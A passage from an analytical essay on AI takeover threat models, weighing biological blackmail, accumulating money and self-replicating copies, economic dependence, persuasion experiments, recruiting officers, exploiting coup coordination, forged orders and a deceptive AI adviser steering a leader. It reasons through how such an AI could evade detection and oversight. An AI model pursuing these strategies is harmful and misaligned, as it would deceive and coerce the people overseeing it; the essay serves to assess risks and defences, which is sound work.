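The AI would also have to prove that it had the weapon. A small outbreak would be convincing, but it would give scientists a sample to study. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, although authorisation took most of a year. Defenders with AI of their own might move faster. Each improvement in vaccines or protective equipment would weaken the threat, so governments would have a strong reason to pretend to comply while working on a defence.

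An AI that depends on people has a further problem, because carrying out its threat would destroy the AI too. A government might assume the AI is bluffing and refuse its demands. But the government might also hesitate, since a misaligned AI may not care about its own survival and a mistake could kill billions of people. Robots would make the threat more believable by giving the AI a way to survive without people.

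An AI could sustain a threat to retaliate if attacked more easily than a demand for obedience. States have mostly used nuclear weapons this way, to deter attack. An AI could threaten to release a pathogen if governments bombed the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes, then use the time gained to build robots. This seems the most plausible role for biological blackmail. The threat would deter commanders from sending human pilots as much as automated aircraft, because they would fear the same retaliation either way.

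The AI might instead demand command of the armed forces, in which case military automation would result from the blackmail. Steckler's bottlenecks would then protect people, since no government could replace the crews of its ships and aircraft in a week. A government that had already automated its forces could hand them over almost at once, before anyone had time to develop a vaccine.

### What armed forces can do

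Before an attack, armed forces can do little unless someone finds the laboratory, which they could then raid or bomb. Finding it may be hard, because a laboratory is much smaller than a robot factory and might look like any other laboratory. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from RAND exercises about a viral threat in a world with advanced AI. The capabilities it proposes for governments include biological surveillance, early warning systems and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. None of these depends much on whether a country's tanks and aircraft have human crews.

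After a release, soldiers can deliver medicines, set up field hospitals, enforce quarantines and guard power stations. Their numbers and practice in emergencies help, but soldiers can also catch and spread the disease.

A human-run force is most useful against the AI's own infrastructure. As an invented example, suppose an AI needs five years after a pandemic to become secure, and surviving human forces have a 20 percent chance each year of destroying it. Its chance of surviving that long is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If controlling most of the remaining weapons cut the yearly risk to 5 percent, its chance would rise to 77 percent. A pathogen and a captured arsenal can therefore be more dangerous together, although people usually present them as alternatives.

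An arsenal would also help an AI attack people who have isolated themselves, the group a pathogen is least able to reach. The RAND report notes that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes on surviving population centres followed it. An AI could carry out those strikes more easily if militaries had already given it authority over the missiles.

Disease can also disable human crews but not drones, so an uncrewed force under human command could keep working while soldiers were ill, as long as enough healthy people remained to launch and repair the drones. Against this threat alone, such a force might be safer than a crewed one. But a few commanders in a sealed bunker would be close to the single point of failure that Torges warns about, and a misaligned AI that gained control of their network would have an army that disease could not stop.

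A military could reduce this weakness without automating command. It could keep some crews isolated at all times and rotate them, as it already does in effect with submarines. These crews would need their own stocks of food, fuel and protective equipment, and a way to check where an attack came from without relying on the same AI systems as everyone else.

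## Money, companies and infrastructure

Robot factories and laboratories cost money, so an AI without a government behind it would have to get rich before it could build either. Money might also bring power more directly. The AI would have to earn or steal money, keep others from taking it, spend it on labour and computing power, and use those to gain physical force or make people depend on the AI. Banks, courts and police can interfere at each step.

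### Earning it or stealing it

The best AI models make money in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, negotiating with suppliers and handling refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average.

Real customers are harder to win. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses, each with $1,000 and a bank account. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales and total losses of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least because it spent little. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, but only 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business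 run by people. At the human rate, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698, nearly enough to cover its losses. So the models may not be far from breaking even, although three days is a short trial for a new business.

The rules of that test banned unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test without such a ban. The startup gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, but no customer paid them. Email providers blocked some of the spam, and the startup cancelled the invoices after people complained. Ordinary commercial defences stopped these models before any court or police had to act.

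Trading needs no customers, but AI agents haven't shown much skill at it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market. No run showed a statistically significant gain beyond what exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. The models' stock picks did no better than randomly chosen stocks from the same sector.

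Agents trading real money did worse. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 cryptocurrency accounts run by copies of one model for 21 days. Only 16.2 percent made a profit, partly because the contest charged deliberately high fees. At one point, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. This is a problem for the idea that an AI could get rich by running millions of copies of itself, since copies making similar trades would bid up the same prices and then try to sell at the same time.

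Theft could pay better. According to Anthropic, an attacker took more than $120 million in November 2025 by exploiting a rounding error in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application. AI models could already find such flaws that year, but barely at a profit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, AI agents examined 2,849 new blockchain programs and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In simulation, GPT-5 earned $3,694 from them at a cost of $3,476. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the profit margin is probably wider now.

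These experiments are weak evidence about an AI capable of takeover, which would presumably be far better at business than the models of 2026. Even if such an AI became very rich, it would still have to keep its money.

### Owning things without being a person

The law generally treats an AI as somebody's software, so it can't own a company or open a bank account in its own name. It could use a human partner's name, but the partner could then take the money. It could also use a cryptocurrency wallet, which in practice belongs to whoever has the secret key.

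*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how an AI might use such a wallet to become independent of its developer. First, its expected revenue has to cover its running costs. The paper cites one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing blog posts, and another system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with that revenue and that running cost would make a profit of about $32 a week. The company hosting it could still shut it down, however much money it had.

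The next step is to buy space on other computers and start copies there. The AI then survives if new copies appear faster than people can remove them. Suppose the number of copies grows by 10 percent a day through copying and shrinks by 15 percent a day through removals. After a month, only about a fifth would be left. If the two rates were reversed, there would be more than four times as many as at the start. Hosting companies could keep copying slower than removal by checking who their customers are.

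No bank can close a cryptocurrency wallet, but police can sometimes seize the funds in it by obtaining the private key. In February 2022, US authorities seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion that hackers had stolen from an exchange in 2016. The seizure came five and a half years after the theft, and an AI could do a lot with its money in that time.

Some lawmakers want to make it easier for AI to hold property. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed type of company through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and answer lawsuits within a supervised trial. Delaware was still considering the idea on 19 November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). At least one person would still have to be involved (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*).

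Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). An Ohio bill would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company director (Ohio Legislative Service Commission analysis). Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that giving leading AI systems personhood would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

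Legal personhood would let courts protect an AI's property from thieves and dishonest partners, but it would also let them know what the AI owned. Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of personhood because a court could then freeze the AI's assets or make it carry insurance. The weakness of this approach is that AI companies would be cheap to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument that owners could spread their activity over many companies with hardly any money in each. A court that shut down one of these companies would have little to seize.

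### From a bank balance to an army

AI agents can already hire people. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it bungled their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. By September the shop was losing money fast (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). The two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026), so a company run by people is responsible for them and can overrule the AI. An AI acting on its own would need a front company, or workers who didn't know whom they worked for.

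The AI would also need to spend carefully. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data and services for a client. Nine fell for a dishonest seller's trap at least once. Estimated waste ranged from $21 of every $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to about $71 for GPT-6 Luna. Criminals who sell weapons or forged documents would be harder to deal with than the sellers in this test, and an AI they cheated would have little legal recourse.

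Matching an army would take far more money. The United States spent about $997 billion on its military in 2024. At that rate, the $120 million from the Balancer theft would last a little over an hour. It would pay for less than a third of the equipment in Steckler's one army company. To earn as much as the US military spends, an AI would need about 66 million vending machines as profitable as GPT-6 Astra's simulated one, or roughly one for every five Americans.

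An AI wouldn't have to match that budget to be dangerous, since a coup needs only a small force. But even with enough money, it would have trouble buying tanks and missiles, because manufacturers need government permission to export them and most governments wouldn't knowingly sell them to a private buyer. Rifles, small drones and mercenaries are easier to buy, but police can intercept them. In March 2004, Zimbabwean authorities arrested more than 60 mercenaries whose plane had landed in Harare to collect weapons for a planned, privately funded coup in small, oil-rich Equatorial Guinea.

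The best historical case for wealth turning into military power is the East India Company, which began as a trading business and had about 200,000 soldiers in India by the early 1800s. However, it had a charter from the British state, expanded while the Mughal Empire was collapsing, and from 1765 could pay its soldiers with taxes from Bengal. An AI might similarly look for a weak state where it could buy power, but stronger states could still intervene, as Britain eventually did when it took over the company's territories.

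Where the state is strong, money looks like a poor substitute for automated weapons, though it could help an AI make people dependent on its services.

### Handing over the systems

People can come to depend on an AI that owns nothing. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a stronger argument that military automation is unnecessary for takeover. MIRI is a non-profit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence, and the essay gives one author's view. It predicts that people will put AI in charge of finance, power grids and other essential systems "willingly and enthusiastically" because it is profitable, and that by the time the AI becomes dangerous, they will be unable to agree to take those systems back.

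The argument is that an AI able to threaten humanity would be the most capable system available. Businesses want the most capable system they can afford, so such an AI would already be running much of the economy. But a company might keep its strongest model for internal use, in which case a dangerous AI could exist before any power station had installed it.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* answers five counterarguments, the first of which is that people won't let AI into essential systems. It argues that they already do, because the gains are real. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and companies soon treat such savings as normal. This argument is convincing for ordinary businesses, but less so for industries where a regulator can ban a use of AI for every firm at once, so that no firm loses customers by obeying. Even there, a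 country might relax its rules if a rival's economy was growing faster.

The second counterargument is that people will keep control by refusing to let AI act in ways they don't understand. MIRI imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. One studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows them all. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money.

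Wang's results suggest that this condition doesn't yet hold for the models he tested. Moving fast without checking can also ruin a firm. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the company had to be rescued. But firms learn from such accidents to fear unreliable software. A misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity would have every reason to be reliable, so a firm that checked its AI's work carefully would look slow and expensive for years.

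The third and fourth counterarguments are that people would remove a misbehaving AI or, if that failed, shut down large parts of the grid or the economy. MIRI accepts that this is physically possible but doubts that people could agree to do it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so the country dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute instead.

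A tribute is a weak test of what people would do in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land and cleared the airspace within hours. In spring 2020, governments that disagreed on most other issues closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks of one another because of COVID-19. World output fell by about 3 percent that year. Societies can therefore accept enormous disruption and economic loss quickly, even without a central authority to coordinate them.

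In both emergencies, though, the danger was easy to see. An AI that kept electricity and banking running would give people no comparable reason to act. Opposition to the pandemic measures also grew over time, and removing AI from an economy could take much longer than landing aircraft.

The last counterargument is that people will act in time. MIRI thinks each delay will make action harder. If a hospital used to save 100 patients a week and now saves 200 with AI, removing the AI would look like killing 100 people a week, even though it would only return the hospital to a rate everyone had once accepted.

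The more the economy depends on an AI, the higher the risk of takeover must be to justify shutting it down. If a shutdown would prevent a takeover, it is worth its cost when the probability of a takeover without it exceeds that cost divided by the loss from a takeover. Suppose a shutdown would halt a fifth of the roughly $30 trillion US economy for a month, at a cost of $500 billion, and officials value the loss from a takeover at only $100 trillion. They should shut the AI down once they think the risk is above 0.5 percent. If greater dependence raised the cost to $10 trillion, that threshold would rise to 10 percent.

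Even a 10 percent threshold is low for a threat of this kind, so the calculation favours acting early. But officials would have to accept a sure loss now to prevent a disaster that might never have come, and the AI could try to make the risk look smaller than it was. MIRI's forecast of paralysis is plausible if the danger stays hidden, but much less certain if it has already killed people.

### What a government could still do

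If a government decides to act against an AI, and its soldiers and police still take orders from people, the AI's wealth is the easiest thing to take away, because money has value only as long as other people honour it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia could go on fighting because it still had an army, but an AI that had only money would be left with very little. Police could also occupy the AI's offices while a court put new managers in charge of its companies.

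Seizing companies controlled by an AI would do more harm if many people's pensions or jobs depended on them. It would also be harder if the same AI kept the banks' records, because an order to freeze its accounts would have to go through its own software. The government would then need separate copies of the records and staff who could work from them.

Cutting the power can do much less harm than MIRI's examples suggest. The essay cites the 2003 blackout, which hit about 50 million people for 29 hours and contributed to as many as 90 deaths, and the 2021 Texas grid failure, when some 700 people died. But to stop an AI in one data centre, police could disconnect that building and leave the power on in the surrounding city. A national blackout would be necessary only if the AI had spread so widely that nobody could find all its copies. At the 2003 death rate, 29 hours without power across the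 whole United States would kill about 600 people. A longer blackout would be far worse, because water pumps, fuel deliveries and hospitals would begin to fail.

An AI that ran the grid could threaten to cause such a blackout. Its own computers need electricity too, but it could try to keep supplying them while cutting off everyone else. People could respond by operating the grid by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the electricity companies restored it within hours because they still had crews who knew how to close the switches manually at the substations.

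Bombing a data centre would make sense mainly if troops couldn't reach it. If soldiers switch off its computers instead, they can later run different software for hospitals and banks, whereas a destroyed data centre may take years to replace. An attack on a data centre abroad could also start a war, and would achieve little if the AI had copies elsewhere.

All these options depend on people willing to carry them out, so if the armed forces relied on the same AI, a dependence that was hard to end could become permanent. Military automation would make no difference if MIRI is right that governments would never give the order, but that would have to stay true through every accident and change of government.

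A government could make it easier to reverse a decision to automate by paying for trained grid crews, separate financial records and older software that still works. These precautions would look wasteful in every year that nothing went wrong, and a company that dropped them could undercut one that didn't. The competition that MIRI describes would gradually eliminate them unless the law required everyone to keep them. Armed forces would need similar backups, because their bases draw much of their electricity from the civilian grid.

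## Persuasion and the human chain of command

An AI that controlled robot factories, laboratories or a fortune would still face soldiers who could seize them. But it could gain the use of an army that nobody had automated by persuading the soldiers or their commanders. If an AI could do this reliably, keeping human crews on weapons would protect people much less than it seems to.

An AI could try to use the human chain of command to gain military power in four ways. It could persuade the public, and so influence what elected leaders want from the armed forces. It could recruit individual helpers, such as an officer or a network administrator. It could advise a leader honestly most of the time, then deceive them when it mattered. Or it could forge orders, which soldiers might follow without being persuaded of anything. Researchers have measured public persuasion fairly well, but have hardly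 measured the other three.

### What the experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Averaged across versions, the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

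The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, and training for persuasion added as much as 51 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

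Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that this instruction made GPT models less persuasive. But in their two experiments with 19,145 people, every model they compared with a campaign advert was more persuasive than the advert. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 14.

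The models also out-persuade experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations between people and either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had practised against it.

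When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. In another group, a single open argument moved support by 21 points. The secretly persuasive assistant mentioned the policy in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. Its users also rated it as more biased and were less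 willing to keep using it.

These results count against the idea that an AI could quietly win over a whole population through everyday chats. They are less informative about an AI that advises an officer, because an officer who asks every morning about possible threats gives it regular chances to make its case. But a lack of chances only partly explains the weak effect, since people who did receive the hidden arguments still changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation.

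### From signing a petition to joining a coup

AI can also get people to act, if the action is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A short conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Signing required a name and an email address. The first experiment also let people raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The AI increased this by only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

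An officer who joins a plot against the state risks prison or death, must hide the plot from colleagues, and may have to order soldiers to shoot. No experiment has tested persuasion with stakes close to these, and none ethically could. Political loyalties also seem to move less than views on policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study of the 2024 US presidential race in which a six-minute chatbot conversation moved Harris supporters almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump supporters about 2.3 points towards Harris.

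In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed but produced action mostly among people who already sympathised. This suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better to find officers who already had a grievance than to convert loyal ones.

Finding the right people would also help keep the plot secret. Suppose an AI needs ten officers, and each one it approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If one in 20 officers agrees, it has to approach about 200, and the chance that nobody reports it is 13 percent. If it chooses officers well enough that half agree, it has to approach only about 20, and the chance rises to 82 percent. An AI with access to personnel files and private messages might therefore be more dangerous than a more eloquent one without them.

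*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is more confident about recruitment. It cites people who have formed romantic or religious attachments to today's chatbots, and concludes that a superintelligent AI could easily summon "vast hordes of humans willing to do its bidding". The essay concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, so they are a poor guide to how battalion commanders would behave. But an AI might not need commanders at first. One devoted technician could give it access to a network, and recruiting one person is far easier than winning over a unit.

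### What coups have needed

Even experienced human plotters often fail. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh explains the outcomes by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which officers back the side they expect others to back, whatever they think of its cause. A general who privately supports the government may join the rebels to avoid a civil war or to end up on the winning side.

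This theory is worrying because it means an AI might only have to mislead officers about what other officers are doing, rather than persuade them that its cause is good. For example, an army might have 100 unit commanders, ten of whom will rebel whatever happens and 90 of whom will join once they believe half the army has. If everyone knows the truth, the coup stops at ten units. But if false reports convince 40 of the others that half the army has already joined, the true total reaches 50, and the remaining commanders join on the basis of accurate information.

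Control of information has decided coups. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarizes Singh's account of the Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread false claims of mass desertions from the plotters' forces. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

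Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, partly because these generals have more control over what everyone else hears. An AI that summarised reports and passed messages for a whole headquarters would have some of the same control without holding any rank.

But officers usually have other ways to find out what is happening. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and announced that they had won, yet President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an iPhone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can hardly hope to monopolise information. An AI could try to block or imitate many channels at once, which human plotters cannot do, but it would have to keep doing so while thousands of officers telephoned one another.

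Orbach also argues that Singh underrates beliefs about who has the right to rule. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and some senior generals sympathized with them. But once the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, nobody important could support it. An AI has no such claim to obedience, which gives it another reason to work through a person whose authority officers already accept.

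### Forging the orders

An AI could imitate a person with authority instead of winning one over. The plot to kill Hitler in July 1944 shows how false orders can work and how they can fail. The conspirators used an official emergency plan to send troops into Berlin, and many officers believed them when they said the whole army had joined. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government district, went to arrest Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels telephoned Hitler and handed Remer the receiver. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and turned his battalion against the conspirators.

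AI can now imitate voices, so a telephone call would no longer confirm that an order is genuine. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes. The employee was authorized to make payments and believed the request was genuine. A soldier deceived by a forged order would be in much the same position.

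A forged order is less likely to work if it is surprising. In March 2022, hackers posted a crude fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky quickly replied with a real video, and the soldiers fought on. Even if the fake had been more convincing, soldiers would still have wanted confirmation before surrendering. An order to move a convoy or delay a patrol would arouse much less suspicion. Forgery therefore seems most useful for causing a few hours of confusion, which could be enough if the AI had another action planned for that time.

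### Ruling through a front man

A human front man could give an AI authority for longer than a forged order could. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how this might work. The head of the leading AI company secretly has its models trained to be loyal to him. By exaggerating the risks, the models talk officials out of seizing more control, and they persuade the government to merge rival companies into his. They also write his speeches and promote flattering stories about him on social media. After an ally wins the presidency, the CEO gradually replaces the president's advisers and comes to rule in the president's name, much as the shoguns, Japan's military leaders, governed in the emperor's.

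In the story, the AI really does obey the chief executive. If it were instead using him and planned to discard him later, as Forethought also warns could happen to the leader of an AI-enabled coup, events would look almost identical from the outside, and he might not know that he was being used.

The scenario doesn't show persuasion succeeding against a human-run force, though it seems to support the view that military automation is unnecessary. The chief executive could probably launch a military coup but has no need to. By that point, however, the Pentagon has already asked his AI to develop software for autonomous weapons, and the AI has hidden back doors in it that would let it turn the arsenal on anyone who resisted. The scenario also assumes that one company is well ahead of all others and that nobody can detect the models' true loyalties.

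The comparison with Japan suggests that an AI ruling through a president would lack command of the army if the army still consisted of people. Shoguns could rule because they commanded the warriors and the emperor did not. Here the soldiers would answer to the president, who could order them to shut the AI down if he discovered the deception. To prevent this, the AI would have to keep him ignorant, dependent or afraid, and then do the same with his successor.

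The AI could also make itself popular, so that leaders would hesitate to act against it. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that this would be the best strategy for an AI that can shape beliefs widely but cannot yet seize infrastructure safely. Results from Velez and colleagues suggest that the AI would struggle to win popularity through hidden arguments. Being useful might work better and would not require deception until later.

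### The trusted adviser

A leader who would never knowingly serve an AI might still act on its advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which a politician's AI tries to turn him against a longtime human adviser. The AI has been right many times, including once when he ignored it and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, it tells him that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and voters send angry emails. Much of this comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the case for the adviser, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

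The essay argues that comparing such an AI to a salesman is misleading, because the politician has good reasons to trust it. He has done well by believing the AI, and checking everything it says would slow him down, as checking slows down MIRI's cautious investment firm. But his reasoning is flawed, because a good record shows that the AI is competent, not that it shares his aims.

An adviser can also influence a decision without saying anything false, by choosing which options and evidence to emphasise. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 percent of people chose a sponsored book when an AI tried to persuade them, compared with 22 percent in one comparison group and the 20 percent expected by chance. The effect would probably be smaller in government, because people care more about which general they dismiss than about which book they get. But leaders often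 choose between options that look about equally good to them, and even a small influence could then change the decision.

A dishonest AI adviser may be hard to catch by how it talks. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who either discussed policy, money or health with an AI or read information cards. They defined manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A monitor that counted such techniques could therefore miss the conversations that changed people's beliefs or behaviour the most.

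The essay on misaligned advisers answers three objections: that governments will adopt AI slowly, that people resist unwelcome beliefs, and that somebody will expose the lie. Its reply to the first is convincing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to put leading AI models on all the Pentagon's networks, classified and unclassified. Its replies to the other two depend heavily on the assumption that one AI, or several colluding AIs, controls most of what a leader sees. Leaders who meet their generals in person and read reports that no AI has summarised would be much harder to isolate. The essay suggests, among other measures, using AI systems with conflicting goals to check one another and preventing copies of the same AI from sharing memory.

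Exposing a misaligned AI might not be enough to stop it either. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, researchers warn a committee of government and company officials that the company's most advanced AI may be working against them. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The scenario shows how an AI could stay in use without persuading its users that the accusation was false, as long as they were more afraid of falling behind.

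### What soldiers can refuse

Persuading soldiers to do something they consider wrong is much harder than capturing machines. An AI might control a thousand drones with one stolen credential, but to turn a thousand soldiers against their own parliament it would have to get each of them to agree to fire, and any of them could warn others. Losing Torges's safety valve to automation would therefore make a large difference in an openly illegal seizure of power.

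Much of what an AI might want from an army is less unusual. Soldiers already guard factories, bomb foreign targets and arrest people their commanders describe as terrorists. A deceived president could lawfully order them to do these things to the AI's opponents, and the soldiers might see no reason to refuse, as in the Chinese ship incident.

A leader could also remove the officers most likely to object. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin dismissed more than 30,000 Soviet officers, and three of the country's five marshals were dead by the end of 1939. The army kept obeying him. If an AI adviser could make a leader this suspicious of the officer corps, it would not have to persuade the officers themselves.

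Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is least useful when the AI wants the army to do nothing, because there is no order to refuse. If an adviser convinced a president that a robot factory was harmless, the troops nearby would stay in barracks. A government could give commanders standing permission to act against a dangerous AI without waiting for orders, but an AI could then try to deceive a commander into believing that the government itself had fallen under an AI's control.

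An AI that ruled secretly through people would also have to keep up the deception. If the risk of exposure were 5 percent each year, the AI would have a 36 percent chance of staying hidden for 20 years and an 8 percent chance of staying hidden for 50. If it were exposed, soldiers could turn against it, unless it had already persuaded their leaders to replace them with machines.

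## Whether militaries would be taken first or last

Whether an AI would take over the armed forces early or late depends on which of three events people mean. *Adoption* happens when a military puts AI into its offices, networks or weapons. *Covert influence* begins when a misaligned AI shapes what a military believes, buys or does without anyone noticing. *Open force* begins when the AI uses weapons against people who can see that it has turned on them.

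These events can happen years apart and in different orders. Navies have had missile defences that can fire automatically since at least the 1980s, but that software is too simple to have aims, so adopting it gave no AI any influence. In the Chinese ship incident, a chatbot that controlled no weapons nearly caused an armed boarding. An AI might therefore influence a military early and leave open fighting until last. A ban on autonomous weapons would delay the fighting but would do little to stop an AI from influencing a military through the intelligence summaries it writes.

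### What militaries automate first

Steckler sorts the barriers to AI in the US military into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Even small changes can take the military a long time. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the current version in 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

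The military can also be slow to abandon something it has adopted. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Some units started going to war without the Shadows because they had better drones, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. The same culture could keep a misaligned AI in service long after its users began to distrust it, which would weaken any protection that slow adoption offers.

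Software has spread much faster than drones. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told reporters that image recognition raised the number of targets the US military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. At its reported peak, the software could process about 15 times as many targets a day as the military hit, and people still had to fly the aircraft and load the bombs.

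*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) offers a theory of why some military work is easier to automate. AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. A useful prediction needs good data and someone to judge which outcomes are worth having. A ride-hailing company has records of millions of past trips and knows what a good trip looks like. An army has little data about the war it is about to fight, faces an enemy who tries to corrupt what data it has, and may serve a government that can't agree on its war aims.

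Lindsay lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly. War meets few of them. Some error is often tolerable in war, but not in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. Lindsay also revives an objection from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on automated missile defence. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time, in a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes, and that nobody could test it realistically beforehand.

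Lindsay's doubts about what machines can do now look outdated. The essay treats long chains of reasoning as a weakness of AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned and divided up their work for days without human direction. Lindsay's point about the enemy has more support. Steckler describes US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes, and reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. A more capable AI might detect such tricks, but the enemy would have capable AI too.

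If Lindsay is right, militaries will automate their most routine work first, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. These jobs would not give an AI weapons, but they affect which units have fuel, who gets promoted and what commanders believe. Early adoption would therefore give an AI many ways to influence a military covertly but few ways to use force openly. Lindsay also expects AI to make militaries more dependent on people, because someone has to maintain the data and adjust the software. This is only partly reassuring, because the data engineers who do that work are poorly placed to refuse an order to fire.

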